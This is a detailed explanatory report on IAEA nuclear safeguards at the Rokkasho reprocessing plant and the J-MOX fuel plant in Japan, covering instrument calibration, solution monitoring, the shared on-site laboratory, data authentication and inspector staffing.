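Calibration is necessary because the instruments measure pressure, from which the operator has to work out the volume. A thin pipe called a dip tube runs down into the liquid, and air bubbles slowly out of its lower end. The deeper the liquid, the more pressure the air needs. A second tube ends a known distance above the first, and the two pressures together give the depth of liquid above the lower tube, whatever the liquid's density:

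depth = distance between the tube ends × lower pressure ÷ (lower pressure − upper pressure)

To convert depth into volume, engineers add known amounts of liquid to the tank in steps and record the pressure after each one. The IAEA checked this work at three levels, depending on the vessel's importance. For the least important vessels, it derived its own equations from JNFL's readings. For more important ones, inspectors watched at least one complete calibration run and recorded the data independently. For the most important, they fully inspected three runs.

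The most effort went into the input tank, where an error would do the most damage. This tank receives the dissolved fuel, and the operator makes its first accurate measurement of the plutonium there. A calibration error of half a per cent would make the books misstate a full year's plutonium by 40 kilograms, or five significant quantities.

Ehinger and Johnson describe the calibration work as cumbersome and slow. The crews often set up their equipment inside cells that JNFL would later seal, so future recalibrations will have to start from accessible corridors outside and may use different pipes. If a new result differs from the old one, it may be hard to tell whether the tank or the method has changed. Ehinger and Johnson recommend that future plants install permanent calibration equipment and use it from the first run.

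The IAEA also needed to know that nobody altered a cell after inspectors had checked it. Inspectors returned to randomly chosen cells just before the builders closed them to trace and document the critical pipes. At the project office's request, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy, developed a laser rangefinder that records the inside of a cell in three dimensions. Inspectors can measure pipes and structures from the scan, and a later scan of the same cell should reveal any change. But in 2010 the instrument still needed modification before anyone could take it back into contaminated areas, so the IAEA had no ready way to compare the cells with the original scans.

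Operators may be unable to hand over some drawings because they contain commercial secrets or would help someone else build a similar plant. Ehinger and Johnson recommend keeping these at the plant, in a controlled area under both IAEA and state seals, so that neither party can open it without the other noticing. Inspectors can often verify a sensitive component indirectly, by observing tests or checking the equipment around it.

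### What went wrong

Japanese engineers built an exact copy of the input tank at a demonstration facility before making the real one, but the real tank still had a serious design flaw. Its dip tubes ran inside sheaths that kept them steady during mixing. In cold commissioning, when the operator tests equipment without nuclear material, air from the tubes collected under the sheaths and caused false pressure readings. In liquid two metres deep, a reading wrong by the equivalent of one centimetre would produce the half per cent error described above. At the IAEA's request, JNFL cut the sheaths away, which was slow and expensive.

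The fault was found while people could still enter the cell. If it had gone unnoticed until the plant was handling spent fuel, the repair would have been far harder, and the false readings could have affected every batch in the meantime. Johnson and Ehinger still strongly recommend building copies of important tanks, but they want the IAEA and the state to take an active part in verifying the test results.

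JNFL gave the IAEA preliminary design information very early, which allowed inspectors to visit the site and estimate the staff they would need. It should also have allowed them to ask for changes, but JNFL's contracts made changes very difficult even while the plant was still being designed. The IAEA was partly responsible too, because it could not yet state its requirements and was unsure of its overall approach. The forum delivered its recommendations in May 1992 and construction began the following year, which left little time to turn general advice into engineering requirements.

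The IAEA also had trouble with its inspection software, which had to gather instrument readings, the operator's declarations and laboratory results, and alert inspectors when these disagreed. Ehinger and Johnson say that the agency began this system "much too late", so the format of JNFL's declarations and the way the company transmitted them had to change, at considerable cost. The operator, the state and the IAEA each need their own data system, and the three have to exchange information while remaining independent. According to Johnson and Ehinger, all three found it costly and frustrating to design these systems when the plant was almost complete, and the results were worse than they could have been.

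### J-MOX, the second attempt

The IAEA had a chance to apply these lessons at J-MOX, the neighbouring plant that will turn Rokkasho's mixed powder into fuel assemblies. J-MOX has a design capacity of 130 tonnes a year. It will be fully automated, and when it opens it will be one of the most complex plants under IAEA safeguards. The agency started a project for it in 2005, when it received the first design information, five years before construction began. In *J-MOX Project*, Chew, Emmer and colleagues from the IAEA, the Japan Safeguards Office and JNFL give a participants' account of how the work is organised.

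The main change from Rokkasho was a joint technical committee, set up in early 2006, whose members are the IAEA, JNFL, the Japan Safeguards Office and the office's contractor, the Nuclear Material Control Center. For every shared instrument or program, the committee reviews the requirements, then the concept, the test plans and the test results, and it must approve each stage before work moves to the next. This addresses the trouble with authentication at Rokkasho, because the IAEA can object to an instrument before anyone builds it. A separate working group handles inspection procedures and design verification. Both bodies meet twice a year, mostly at Rokkasho, and since 2023 the IAEA, the Japan Safeguards Office and JNFL have also held video meetings every two weeks.

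In these video meetings, JNFL has shown the IAEA three-dimensional models of the plant and led virtual tours of selected rooms, so the parties can agree where an instrument should go before the room exists. The sheaths in the input tank at Rokkasho showed how expensive it is to correct equipment after it is built. Moving an instrument in the model costs almost nothing, though this only helps if JNFL then builds what the model shows.

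The committee has not solved every problem with shared equipment. Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States is developing an instrument, under contract to JNFL, to measure the material left behind in glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which the plant handles plutonium powder. Residue of this kind caused the long dispute at the Tokai fuel factory. In 2024 the IAEA was still working out how to split the instrument's signals securely and authenticate its data, and had only recently asked to collaborate with Los Alamos on the problem. This work started earlier than at Rokkasho, where authentication often came after installation, but the instrument was already well into development.

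JNFL began building J-MOX in October 2010 and planned to finish in 2012. Work stopped in 2011 after the Fukushima Daiichi accident. Over the next decade, while JNFL waited for approval under the new safety rules, it completed a building for utilities but built little of the main process building beyond its foundations. Work on the main building resumed in September 2022.

The long halt made part of the early planning obsolete. The IAEA first drafted its inspection approach for J-MOX in 2006 and later had to revise it to fit its newer plan for Japan as a whole. It had based its original cost estimate on a 2012 opening, so it also had to allow for more than ten years of inflation.

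After construction resumed, the IAEA assigned more staff and money to meet JNFL's official schedule, which called for completing the plant in the second half of 2024. Chew and colleagues warned that any further delay would mean paying the project's staff for longer, storing equipment that had already shipped so that it didn't deteriorate, and possibly upgrading or replacing hardware and software before anyone had used them. Surveillance cameras carried little risk because the IAEA could send them to other plants and buy new ones later, but it could not do the same with instruments made specially for J-MOX.

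In August 2024 JNFL delayed completion again, to fiscal year 2027, which ends in March 2028, according to World Nuclear News. Construction was only about 17 per cent complete at the end of that July, according to Aomori Prefecture. As of mid-2026, the target was still fiscal year 2027.

In 2026 safety approval was still the main obstacle for J-MOX. The regulator does not allow Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL) to install equipment, including the IAEA's, until the relevant reviews are complete. In May 2026 it approved JNFL's third application. According to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, that application covered about 500 pieces of equipment, including mixers, grinders and machines for inspecting fuel pellets. In September JNFL told the regulator that it was using its experience with J-MOX to prepare the reprocessing plant's application.

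Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (2026) provisionally plans to start making fuel at J-MOX in fiscal year 2030, with about 2 tonnes of plutonium in the first year. If the company keeps to that plan, the IAEA will have spent about 25 years preparing to inspect the plant before it produces any fuel.

### How early to start

Ehinger and Johnson conclude that the operator, the state and the inspectorate should start talking at the earliest stage of a plant's design and continue until its decommissioning. *Safeguards for radioactive wastes from spent fuel reprocessing at UP3*, about a French plant at La Hague that opened in 1989, similarly reports that considering safeguards early had helped to identify ways to simplify inspection without making it less effective.

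At Rokkasho, the IAEA had the preliminary drawings early enough to request changes but could not say what it wanted changed, and JNFL's contracts soon made changes expensive. Starting talks early is therefore not enough, and an inspectorate also needs a definite list of requirements before the operator signs its main construction contracts.

J-MOX shows the opposite risk, that equipment may age in storage if the inspectorate buys it long before the plant is ready. A sensible compromise would be to agree early on the features that are hard to change later, such as tank shapes, cable routes, data formats and space for instruments, but to buy the electronics only once the construction schedule is firm.

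At the older reprocessing plant at Tokai, the IAEA had little or no influence on the early design. The plant began operating in 1978, and the first attempts to add safeguards equipment were inadequate or unusable. In 1987, the year it began planning for Rokkasho, the IAEA started an improvement programme at Tokai that took about ten years. The programme initially covered 28 needs, and by 1995 the IAEA had reduced the remaining work to 11 tasks. The programme showed that the IAEA did not understand the plant's operations well enough and that safeguards had not been a priority in building or running the plant.

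Some of these problems could be fixed later. Tokai's original measuring systems could not send data to a computer, so the plant had to install new ones as the technology became available. Ehinger and Johnson consider the resulting records of tank liquid levels very valuable, despite their limitations. Inspectors who arrive late can therefore still obtain useful evidence, which matters for chip factories that are already running.

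Other omissions were permanent or almost permanent. Ehinger and Johnson write that installing data lines in a finished reprocessing plant is almost impossible. An automatic sampling system that inspectors could trust would have reduced their workload at Tokai, but the IAEA concluded that adding one would be too intrusive and expensive.

The plant's waste also created a lasting safeguards obligation. After acid has dissolved the fuel, the chopped metal tubes that held it still contain traces of plutonium. The IAEA strongly recommended setting the tubes in cement, which would have made the plutonium impractical to recover and allowed the agency to stop safeguarding them. Tokai did not do this, so the tubes remained under safeguards even after the operator removed them from its stock records. A remote-handling store dating from the early 1990s makes it theoretically possible, though difficult,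 for inspectors to check them.

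## Equipping the site with instruments and a laboratory

At Rokkasho, the IAEA and its Japanese partners were able to install instruments along almost the whole route from the fuel ponds to the store for finished powder. Ehinger and Johnson count more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras, which produce hundreds of signals. Some instruments measure plutonium, but many only record when an object or a batch of liquid passed a certain point, so that inspectors can compare this with the operator's declaration.

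Most of the equipment is unattended, meaning it records with no inspector present. One reason was the plant's remoteness. Ehinger and Johnson suggest that at a plant within easy reach of Vienna, the IAEA could rely more on inspectors and less on expensive automatic systems.

### Fuel ponds and shearing cells

Fuel arrives in heavy casks, which the operator unloads under water because water absorbs the radiation. Twelve cameras film the storage ponds from above. Six underwater cameras in the unloading bays show whether each cask leaves empty and whether anyone has put a shield in front of the radiation detectors. Every fuel assembly passes these detectors as it moves through the unloading canals. Eight detectors record neutrons and eight record gamma rays.

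Spent fuel gives off both neutrons and gamma rays. Used metal parts, such as the sleeves that surround some fuel assemblies, give off only gamma rays, so inspectors can tell scrap shipments from fuel shipments. The combined signals also show whether fuel is coming in or going out. The system checks every assembly, but only for what the IAEA calls gross defects, where most of the material is missing. It might not reveal that someone had removed a few fuel rods.

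When the operator moves an assembly to be cut up, instruments set into the thick cell walls track it. Each contains a camera, a neutron detector and an ionisation chamber, which measures gamma radiation. A radiation-resistant camera also films each shearing machine. However, inspectors depend on the operator's own cameras to read an assembly's serial number, and the IAEA does not authenticate those pictures. A false picture could hide that one assembly had been swapped for another, although the IAEA's detectors should still record how many went in.

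### Liquids in the tanks

After acid dissolves the fuel, inspectors follow the liquid through 92 vessels using solution monitoring, a continuous record of how much each vessel holds. The record comes mainly from the dip tubes, whose air pressure gives the level and density of the liquid. On the 12 most important vessels, the inspectorates have their own high-precision instruments connected directly to the tubes. During commissioning, these instruments measured volume to within 0.05 per cent. If the input tank's readings were wrong by that much in the same direction all year, the recorded total of 8 tonnes of plutonium would be off by 4 kilograms, or half a significant quantity. For the other 80 vessels, inspectors receive a copy of the signals from the operator's sensors, most of which are ordinary industrial models.

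A program in the inspectors' office at the site picks out events in these records, such as a tank filling or emptying. It compares each event with the tank's normal pattern and raises an alarm if they differ. It also compares the volume that left one tank with the volume that reached the next.

Suppose the program finds that one tank lost 5,000 litres and the next gained 4,980. With an error of 0.05 per cent, each figure is uncertain by 2.5 litres, and the difference between them by √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5 litres. A gap of 20 litres is therefore too large to be measurement error, and an inspector would ask whether the liquid had stayed in a pipe or gone somewhere else. At the plutonium concentration of the liquid that leaked at Thorp, 20 litres would contain about 46 grams of plutonium. A diverter would need about 174 such transfers to collect 8 kilograms, and each would leave a gap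 in the record. A gap between vessels with industrial sensors would have to be larger to stand out.

Inspectors at Karlsruhe had done a simpler version of this by hand, copying events for 25 tanks from the plant's paper charts. They used the results several times to resolve discrepancies or confirm the operator's declarations. The charts belonged to the operator, but Ehinger and Johnson note that falsifying several of them so that they agreed with one another would have taken great effort. The same reasoning applies to Rokkasho's 92 vessels.

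As Johnson and Ehinger point out, solution monitoring measures volume and density but not the concentration of plutonium. Someone could remove solution and replace it with the same volume of acid, leaving the level unchanged. The density might shift, but only a chemical analysis would show how much plutonium was missing. Inspectors also check that neptunium, another element that forms in reactor fuel, goes where the operator's declared process would send it, because it might end up elsewhere if someone secretly ran the process differently.

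### Plutonium in the waste

Inspectors need their own measurement of the waste, because a diverter could hide a loss by overstating the plutonium in it. The difficulty is that other radioactive elements give off so much radiation that they mask the plutonium. Rokkasho's instruments therefore measure curium-244, an isotope that emits many neutrons, and infer the plutonium from it:

plutonium in the waste = curium in the waste × (plutonium ÷ curium in the dissolved fuel)

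The on-site laboratory measures the ratio of plutonium to curium in a sample from the input tank. Suppose the dissolved fuel contains 200 grams of plutonium for each gram of curium. If the neutrons from a drum of chopped metal tubes indicate 0.05 grams of curium, the drum should hold 10 grams of plutonium.

This works only if the residue in the tubes has the same ratio of plutonium to curium as the dissolved fuel. Specialists still disagreed about that when Ehinger and Johnson wrote. If plutonium is harder to dissolve than curium, more of it will stay behind, and the calculation will understate the amount in the drum. Ehinger and Johnson describe the inspectors' measurement as only semi-quantitative. JNFL measures the same drums by another technique, which does not rely on the curium neutrons, and agreement between the two results is better evidence than either alone.

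The instrument for vitrified waste also has to confirm that the canister contains glass. Recovering plutonium from glass is impractical, so the IAEA can stop safeguarding it once the operator has mixed it in, but plutonium in liquid would still need safeguards. Water slows neutrons, so the instrument compares the numbers of slow and fast neutrons, and an excess of slow ones would reveal liquid. Detectors at different positions show whether the canister is full, and cameras on the route show whether the operator presents the same canister twice.

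For large crates of less radioactive waste, the operator supplies the curium ratio based on which building the waste came from. The parties established these ratios during the test runs. A ratio supplied this way is weaker evidence than one from the inspectors' own laboratory, because labelling a crate with the wrong building would make the plutonium estimate wrong.

### Powder and the finished product

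JNFL turns the purified solution into mixed-oxide powder inside glove boxes. On the boxes are mounted 142 neutron detectors, which show how much plutonium each box holds. Each detector also picks up neutrons from neighbouring boxes, so a computer works out which distribution of powder would account for the readings. Engineers calibrated the system by putting known amounts of plutonium through the boxes. The detectors show whether powder is moving as declared and how much remains in the boxes after cleaning.

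The powder goes into cans, and three cans go into a canister. The Improved Plutonium Canister Assay System then measures the plutonium by neutron coincidence counting, without opening the canister. Some plutonium isotopes, mainly plutonium-240, split by themselves and release several neutrons at once, while other reactions in the powder release single neutrons. The instrument counts neutrons that arrive almost together, which gives the amount of plutonium-240.

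To calculate the total mass of plutonium from the mass of plutonium-240, inspectors need to know what share of the plutonium is plutonium-240. Suppose a canister contains 2 kilograms of plutonium-240. If the true share is 25 per cent, the canister holds 8 kilograms of plutonium, but if an operator falsely declared a share of 20 per cent, inspectors would calculate 10 kilograms from the same reading. Three gamma-ray detectors, one facing each can, therefore check the declared isotopes. Moisture in the powder would also distort the neutron count, so the instrument has two rings of neutron detectors that respond differently to moisture.

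A scale inside the same instrument weighs each canister before and after the operator fills it. The scale is accurate to within 0.042 per cent, which would be about 21 grams on a 50-kilogram load. Neutron detectors and eight cameras then track the canister along the corridors to the store.

In the store, two cameras overlook the storage pits, and a separate system of neutron detectors, a camera and a metal seal covers the entrances and exits. The two systems are independent, so if one fails, the other should still show whether anything moved. Safeguards on the recovered uranium are simpler because it is much less sensitive. Inspectors check randomly selected bottles with a portable detector and scale, and cameras and seals cover its store.

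### Who shares the instruments

Ehinger and Johnson describe 18 categories of equipment, plus software. The IAEA shares 12 of the 18 with Japan's inspectors and another five with both Japan's inspectors and the operator. It has only one to itself, the portable equipment for checking uranium. Joint use is therefore normal at Rokkasho, as the LASCAR forum had advised.

Besides saving space, sharing spreads a cost that Johnson and Ehinger consider beyond the IAEA's means at a large commercial reprocessing plant.

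Japan's inspectors belong to the state that the IAEA is inspecting, so if the IAEA shares an instrument with them, it needs assurance that nobody has altered, removed or substituted the data. It also has to consider whether the state could use what it knows about the instrument to help the operator defeat the instrument. Ehinger and Johnson compare the protection needed for unattended systems with what banks and intelligence agencies expect for sensitive information.

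Authentication covers the whole path from the sensor to the inspector's computer. Engineers put electronics in enclosures that reveal tampering and run cables through protected conduit. Software can digitally sign each record so that inspectors can detect any later change. Inspectors can send a pulse of light down an optical cable and time the reflections to check whether someone has cut into it. They can also test a detector's response by placing a sealed radioactive source of known strength beside it.

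Each method protects only part of the data's path. For example, at the 80 vessels where the IAEA copies the operator's signal, a digital signature applied after the copying point shows that nobody changed the data later, but not that the sensor was reading the tank correctly. So inspectors still have to compare neighbouring tanks, check pressures with portable gauges, and take samples at short notice.

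Joint use could also let the operator see the IAEA's measurement before making its own declaration, and adjust its figures to match. The IAEA's policy is normally to withhold its verification data from both the operator and the state until it has received the declaration. On a shared instrument, this may require different passwords or a delay before the other users can see the data. The policy also gives the IAEA an interest in how quickly the operator can prepare its accounts.

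These costs can outweigh the benefit of sharing an instrument. For example, the original plan was for inspectors to share the operator's instrument for measuring drums of waste from the powder line, but authenticating it would have cost more than they could justify. Instead, they bring a gamma-ray detector on a trolley and remeasure a random selection of drums. Each measurement takes about 15 minutes and should detect less than a gram of plutonium. This works only because the drums stay put and inspectors can return to them, which they can't do with a batch of solution.

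Ehinger and Johnson conclude that it might have been cheaper overall for the IAEA to own and control its measuring equipment. Sharing equipment avoids the need to buy a second instrument but requires authentication, so it saves money only if authentication costs less than the instrument.

They offer this as a possibility and do not claim to have costed it. Johnson and Ehinger believe that early coordination and testing could have avoided much of the cost of adding authentication later, so a shared instrument designed for authentication from the start might still be cheaper in some cases.

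Even separately owned instruments would need protection. The IAEA's own pressure instruments are connected to the operator's dip tubes, inside the operator's building. Ehinger and Johnson therefore want outside experts to test every system for vulnerabilities, whether or not it is shared. They also accept that a shortage of space will always force some sharing.

The three parties have chosen joint use again at J-MOX. Chew and colleagues expect the plant to have more than 20 unattended measuring systems and more than 50 cameras, which the IAEA, the Japan Safeguards Office and JNFL will divide responsibility for supplying. They hope to reduce costs by standardising components and data-collection software. Several instruments are improved versions of ones that inspectors already use at an older Japanese fuel plant. Once J-MOX is operating, it may show whether sharing is cheaper when authentication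 is part of the design.

Ehinger and Johnson also criticize the equipment at Rokkasho for relying too heavily on cameras. In many difficult places, engineers installed a camera where a more inventive automatic system might have worked, and someone has to review the recordings. Unattended instruments break down, and at a site so far from Vienna, inspectors need to diagnose faults themselves or follow instructions from headquarters. This is easier if the equipment is made of modules they can replace from a stock on site.

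### Why the inspectors have a laboratory

Even with these instruments, inspectors need chemical analysis of the solutions. They have to know the concentration of plutonium in a tank as well as the volume of solution, and the curium ratio to interpret the waste measurements. The IAEA normally sends nuclear samples to its laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, but at Rokkasho it shares a laboratory in JNFL's analysis building with Japan's inspection contractor, the Nuclear Material Control Center.

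The main reason for having a laboratory on site is speed. If a sample took a month to travel to Austria and be analysed, three more ten-day balances would have closed at Rokkasho by then, and the solution would have moved further through the plant. Shipping highly radioactive liquid is also expensive and requires a lot of paperwork. For the older plant at Tokai, an American-backed programme had developed a way to prepare tiny samples on resin beads for transport. The Rokkasho laboratory can work with larger samples than the dried ones sent to Austria and return leftover material to the plant.

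Analysing samples on site also reduces the workload of the IAEA's laboratories in Austria. According to an IAEA fact sheet (2012), those laboratories received about 600 samples of nuclear material a year. The Rokkasho laboratory was handling about 80 a year while the plant was idle, and would be able to handle 350 once the plant was fully operational. Sending all 350 to Austria would have increased the workload there by nearly 60 per cent.

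Even 350 samples are not many for a plant of this size, since at full capacity that is one for every 23 kilograms of plutonium. If inspectors used them all for the ten-day inventory checks, they would have fewer than ten per check, and they also need samples of the material entering and leaving the process. Inspectors therefore cannot make up for poor solution monitoring by testing everything in the laboratory.

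### From the tank to the laboratory

Inspectors track each sample from the tank to the laboratory to guard against someone switching it. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, the IAEA draws up the sampling plan, and most samples are then transferred automatically.

The sample container is a small plastic vial with the air pumped out, inside a protective cartridge. Inspectors' vials start from their own feeding machine, and the operator dispatches them according to the inspectors' schedule. Air pressure carries the cartridge through aluminium tubes at 20 metres a second to one of 23 sampling benches in six buildings. Each bench can serve up to 24 vessels. At the bench, a needle pierces the vial's seal and the vacuum draws in liquid from the chosen vessel. The cartridge then travels through the tubes to the laboratory.

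The operator owns this network and uses it for its own samples. The inspectorates added light sensors at important points to record each passing cartridge and its travel time between the feeding machine, the bench and the laboratory. At full speed, a cartridge covers 200 metres in ten seconds, so a stop long enough for someone to tamper with the vial should show up as a delay. The system also checks that each sampling point is still connected to its declared bench.

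Even a perfectly tracked sample will be unrepresentative if the liquid in the tank is not well mixed. Evaporation before or during sampling can also make a solution appear richer in plutonium than it is. Ehinger and Johnson want designers of future plants to re-examine these problems. They add that Rokkasho's system needs a lot of advance scheduling, which makes surprise sampling hard.

### How the laboratory measures plutonium

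The laboratory's main instruments include a hybrid K-edge densitometer, which uses X-rays, and a mass spectrometer. The laboratory also has instruments for measuring density and light absorption.

The densitometer shines X-rays through the solution. Uranium absorbs X-rays much more strongly above a particular energy, called its K-edge, than just below it. The more uranium there is, the larger the drop in the number that get through:

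uranium concentration = ln(T₁ ÷ T₂) ÷ (Δμ × thickness of the sample)

Here T₁ and T₂ are the fractions of X-rays that get through just below and just above the edge, and Δμ is the known jump in uranium's absorption. The X-rays also make uranium and plutonium emit X-rays at different energies. Analysts compare these emissions to find the ratio of plutonium to uranium, then multiply it by the uranium concentration to get the plutonium concentration (Nuclear Material Control Center, 2026). If a litre contains 200 grams of uranium and the ratio is 1 to 100, it contains 2 grams of plutonium.

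Mass spectrometry takes more work but is more accurate. The instrument turns the sample into charged atoms and sends them through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of lighter atoms more than heavier ones. This separates the isotopes so that analysts can measure their proportions. To find the total amount, they first add a known quantity of a tracer isotope. If they add 1 milligram of tracer and then find five times as much of the isotope they are measuring as tracer, the sample contained about 5 milligrams of that isotope.

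The difference in accuracy matters at Rokkasho's scale. Euratom, which uses the same two methods in Europe, puts the error at less than 1 per cent for the X-ray measurement and about 0.1 per cent for mass spectrometry, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. On 8 tonnes of plutonium, a bias of 1 per cent throughout the year would amount to 80 kilograms, and a bias of 0.1 per cent to 8 kilograms. The best volume measurement at Rokkasho would add an error of only 4 kilograms. Sample analysis is therefore likely to be a bigger source of error than volume measurement, even when analysts use mass spectrometry.

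Inspectors compare their results with the operator's, so errors in JNFL's laboratory can also cause false discrepancies. Sato, Toervenyi and colleagues, from JNFL, the IAEA and the Japanese regulator, describe joint reviews in which outside specialists discussed analytical problems with JNFL's staff and recommended improvements. Such reviews should make later discrepancies easier to interpret.

### Keeping the results independent

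In Austria, samples arrive in anonymous, bar-coded containers, and the analysts do not know which country they came from. The Rokkasho laboratory cannot offer that protection because all its samples come from the adjacent plant. It relies instead on controlling who can handle the samples, instruments and software, and on rules about which data the IAEA may share with Japan.

Outside tests provide another check on the laboratory. Since 2008 it has taken part in more Japanese and international comparisons of analytical methods, according to *Continuous Analytical Performances Monitoring at the On Site Laboratory* (2014). These tests can reveal an inaccurate instrument or a poor procedure. They are less useful against deliberate falsification, because a dishonest analyst could report true results for the test samples and false results for the real ones.

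The inspectors' independence would be hardest to preserve if their laboratory had to close while the plant was running. According to *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (Kikuchi, Sato and Tokai, 2023), written by three JNFL employees, there would be too many samples, each needing too much preparation, to send elsewhere. JNFL has therefore agreed to work with the IAEA and Japan's inspectors on using its own laboratory as the backup. Inspectors would then depend on equipment owned by the company they were inspecting. Kikuchi and colleagues acknowledge that the building was not designed for this purpose and that authenticating the samples and procedures would be difficult. A second inspectors' laboratory would avoid the problem, but it would be expensive and might never be needed.

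### Staff, cost and safety

The Nuclear Material Control Center has reported having 40 chemical analysts across its laboratories at Rokkasho and Tokai. The IAEA also supplies analysts. Their work includes dissolving samples, separating uranium from plutonium and running the instruments, with more than 100 days of travel a year, according to the IAEA vacancy notice *Safeguards Inspector (Radioanalyst)(P3)*.

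The laboratory's running cost is harder to isolate. The Center's fiscal 2026 budget for all its inspections and analyses is 3.48 billion yen, or about $23 million. That also covers inspections throughout Japan and the Tokai laboratory, so the Center must spend much less than this on the Rokkasho laboratory. The IAEA's contribution is additional. Ehinger and Johnson advise settling early who will pay to build and run a shared laboratory, because both can be expensive.

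An inspectorate that handles plutonium takes on some of the duties of a nuclear operator, such as preparing for radioactive releases, which an office that only reviewed camera recordings would not need to do. In November 2025 the Nuclear Material Control Center held an emergency exercise at its Rokkasho centre, simulating an earthquake that damaged a glove-box filter and released radioactive material. Staff practised raising the alarm, limiting contamination, helping casualties and coordinating with JNFL and the regulator.

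### Euratom's laboratories at Sellafield and La Hague

Euratom had faced the same choice in Europe. Its treaty covers all civil nuclear material in member states, including those with nuclear weapons, so it had to inspect the large reprocessing plants in Britain and France. In the early 1990s it concluded that it needed process samples but should avoid transporting them to a central laboratory. It opened on-site laboratories at Sellafield and La Hague about a decade later. The Joint Research Centre, which supplied the analysts, also helped set up the Rokkasho laboratory, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service.

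Two or three analysts travel to the La Hague laboratory each week, about 45 weeks a year. They have analysed around 15,000 samples in a little over two decades, or roughly 700 a year, which is twice the number planned for Rokkasho. Each analyst handles an average of between five and eight samples per week on site. The laboratory closed for only a few extra weeks during the Covid-19 pandemic.

The European laboratories save labour by using mass spectrometry, the slower method, selectively. Casteleyn, Duinslaeger and colleagues (2010) report in *The Euratom Safeguards On-Site Laboratories at the Reprocessing Plants* that analysts measured most samples with X-rays and gamma rays, and only about 10 per cent by mass spectrometry. They used the mass spectrometer to calibrate and check the quicker methods. Analysts at La Hague also use it to settle disagreements with the operator. They measure the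 isotopes in powder with gamma rays, without having to dissolve it.

Casteleyn and colleagues say that measurement errors fell from about 1 per cent at the start of the project to less than 0.1 per cent. The lower figure probably describes mass spectrometry, since the Joint Research Centre claims only "better than 1%" for the X-ray method. Inspectors therefore cannot assume an error below 0.1 per cent for every sample.

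Laboratory results can be ready within days. When the Sellafield laboratory opened, Nuclear Engineering International reported that results would be available within 48 hours, and the Joint Research Centre says that the X-ray method at La Hague takes a few days. Ehinger and Johnson call Rokkasho's results timely but don't give a number of days. A delay of two or three days would fit easily within a ten-day balance period. However, Durst and colleagues reported late results from Rokkasho in 2007, which shows that good instruments alone do not guarantee prompt results.

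The European model is simpler in that Euratom's analysts work for the inspectorate, while at Rokkasho the IAEA shares its laboratory with a contractor of the inspected state. The IAEA gains staff and money by sharing but must take more care to keep its results separate. Euratom's experience suggests that a few travelling specialists can serve a very large plant if the instruments and secure working areas are permanently on site.

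Those instruments do not last as long as the plant. At La Hague, the Joint Research Centre has been upgrading a mass spectrometer and replacing old electronics with digital equipment. Ready-made replacements are seldom available for work with highly radioactive samples, so it has had to develop some of its own. Rokkasho's systems will face the same problem before the plant reaches full production, which JNFL hopes will happen in fiscal 2032. Any instruments in place for the first tests with spent fuel in 2006 will be about 26 years old by then, unless the inspectorates have replaced them. According to a task list from the Nuclear Material Control Center, Japan has been helping the IAEA improve and validate the laboratory's X-ray method since 2019, and the work was still under way in April 2026.

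## Staffing continuous inspection

Rokkasho's instruments can record a transfer of liquid with nobody present, but someone still has to read the record, take a sample if the record looks wrong, and ask the operator what happened. An inspectorate planning a resident team has to work out how many people this takes and whether its agreement with the state allows that many.

### Counting in person-days

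Safeguards agreements measure inspection in person-days. Japan's agreement, printed in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 4 March 1977* (1978), defines one as a day on which a single inspector has access to a plant for no more than eight hours. A full day therefore takes three, and keeping one inspector at a plant around the clock all year takes:

3 shifts × 365 days = 1,095 person-days

The agreement defines a year's work as 300 person-days, so this post would equal 3.65 inspectors. But few people work 300 days a year. If each inspector could spend 220 days at the plant, the post would need five people.

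Inspectors who travel between plants spend far fewer days inspecting. The Nuclear Material Control Center, the contractor that does most of Japan's own inspections, has 30 qualified inspectors, according to its *Human and Financial Resources*. In 2025 its inspectors carried out 1,810 person-days of inspection, or about 60 each if there were also 30 of them that year. They presumably spend the rest of their time on travel, preparation and reports. A resident team would avoid most of the travel but would still have to prepare and write reports, so each post probably needs at least five people.

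Person-days also leave out some of the work. Visits to check a plant against its drawings do not count as inspection, according to *査察とその現状* (2006), an article in ATOMICA, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's online encyclopedia. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited had recorded 58 rounds of such checks at the main reprocessing plant by October 2006, none of which would appear in the inspection totals. The totals would also omit the time an analyst in Vienna spends on data from the plant, because the analyst never enters the plant. Automation can therefore reduce person-days at a plant more than it reduces the inspectorate's staff.

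### The shift pattern at Tokai

The IAEA continuously inspected the older reprocessing plant at Tokai while it was running. The agency kept one inspector on each of three shifts, according to Ehinger and Johnson, and brought in more for the monthly inventory checks. It covered nights because the plant's staff worked in shifts and measured batches of dissolved fuel at all hours.

Tokai reprocessed fuel in campaigns. Between campaigns, the IAEA replaced continuous inspection with periodic visits, according to *再処理施設を対象とする保障措置* (2006), another ATOMICA article. The number of inspection shifts therefore depended on how many days the plant ran. A year with 200 days of operation would have taken 600 person-days for the single post, plus time for the extra inspectors at inventories and for the visits between campaigns.

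The monthly checks needed more people because they covered the whole process at once. The operator chose a cut-off time and declared how much plutonium was in each part of the plant at that moment. Inspectors had to verify those amounts before the liquid moved on. The IAEA's criteria allowed them to leave no more than 4.8 kilograms of plutonium (0.6 of a significant quantity) unverified, which ATOMICA calls a severe standard for a reprocessing plant. If the process held 500 kilograms, they would have to verify 99 per cent of it.

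The yearly stocktaking had a stricter limit of 0.3 of a significant quantity, or 2.4 kilograms of plutonium. Inspectors had fewer places to check, though, because the operator first washed out the process and collected the plutonium in calibrated tanks.

### The plan for Rokkasho

Enlarging the Tokai arrangement would have required a great many inspectors. Rokkasho's designers instead tried to have instruments record the measurements that inspectors would otherwise have watched. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited described this in October 2006, seven months into the tests with spent fuel, as a move away from a system based mainly on inspectors reading gauges in the plant. The detailed inspection rules for the whole plant had been in force since January 2004.

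These rules divided the plant into five accounting areas. Inspectors were to check the inventory every month, using the books, camera records, tank data and samples, and to verify a full stocktaking in each area at least once every 14 months. The IAEA added smaller checks about every ten days. These spread the work more evenly, so a resident team can do more of it without extra inspectors flying in each month.

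ATOMICA's *六ヶ所再処理工場の保障措置* (2007) puts the inspection work under the new system at nearly a third of what Tokai's methods would have required at Rokkasho. The figure predates full operation, so it describes the saving the designers expected. The article does not give the number of person-days behind the comparison or the IAEA's share of them.

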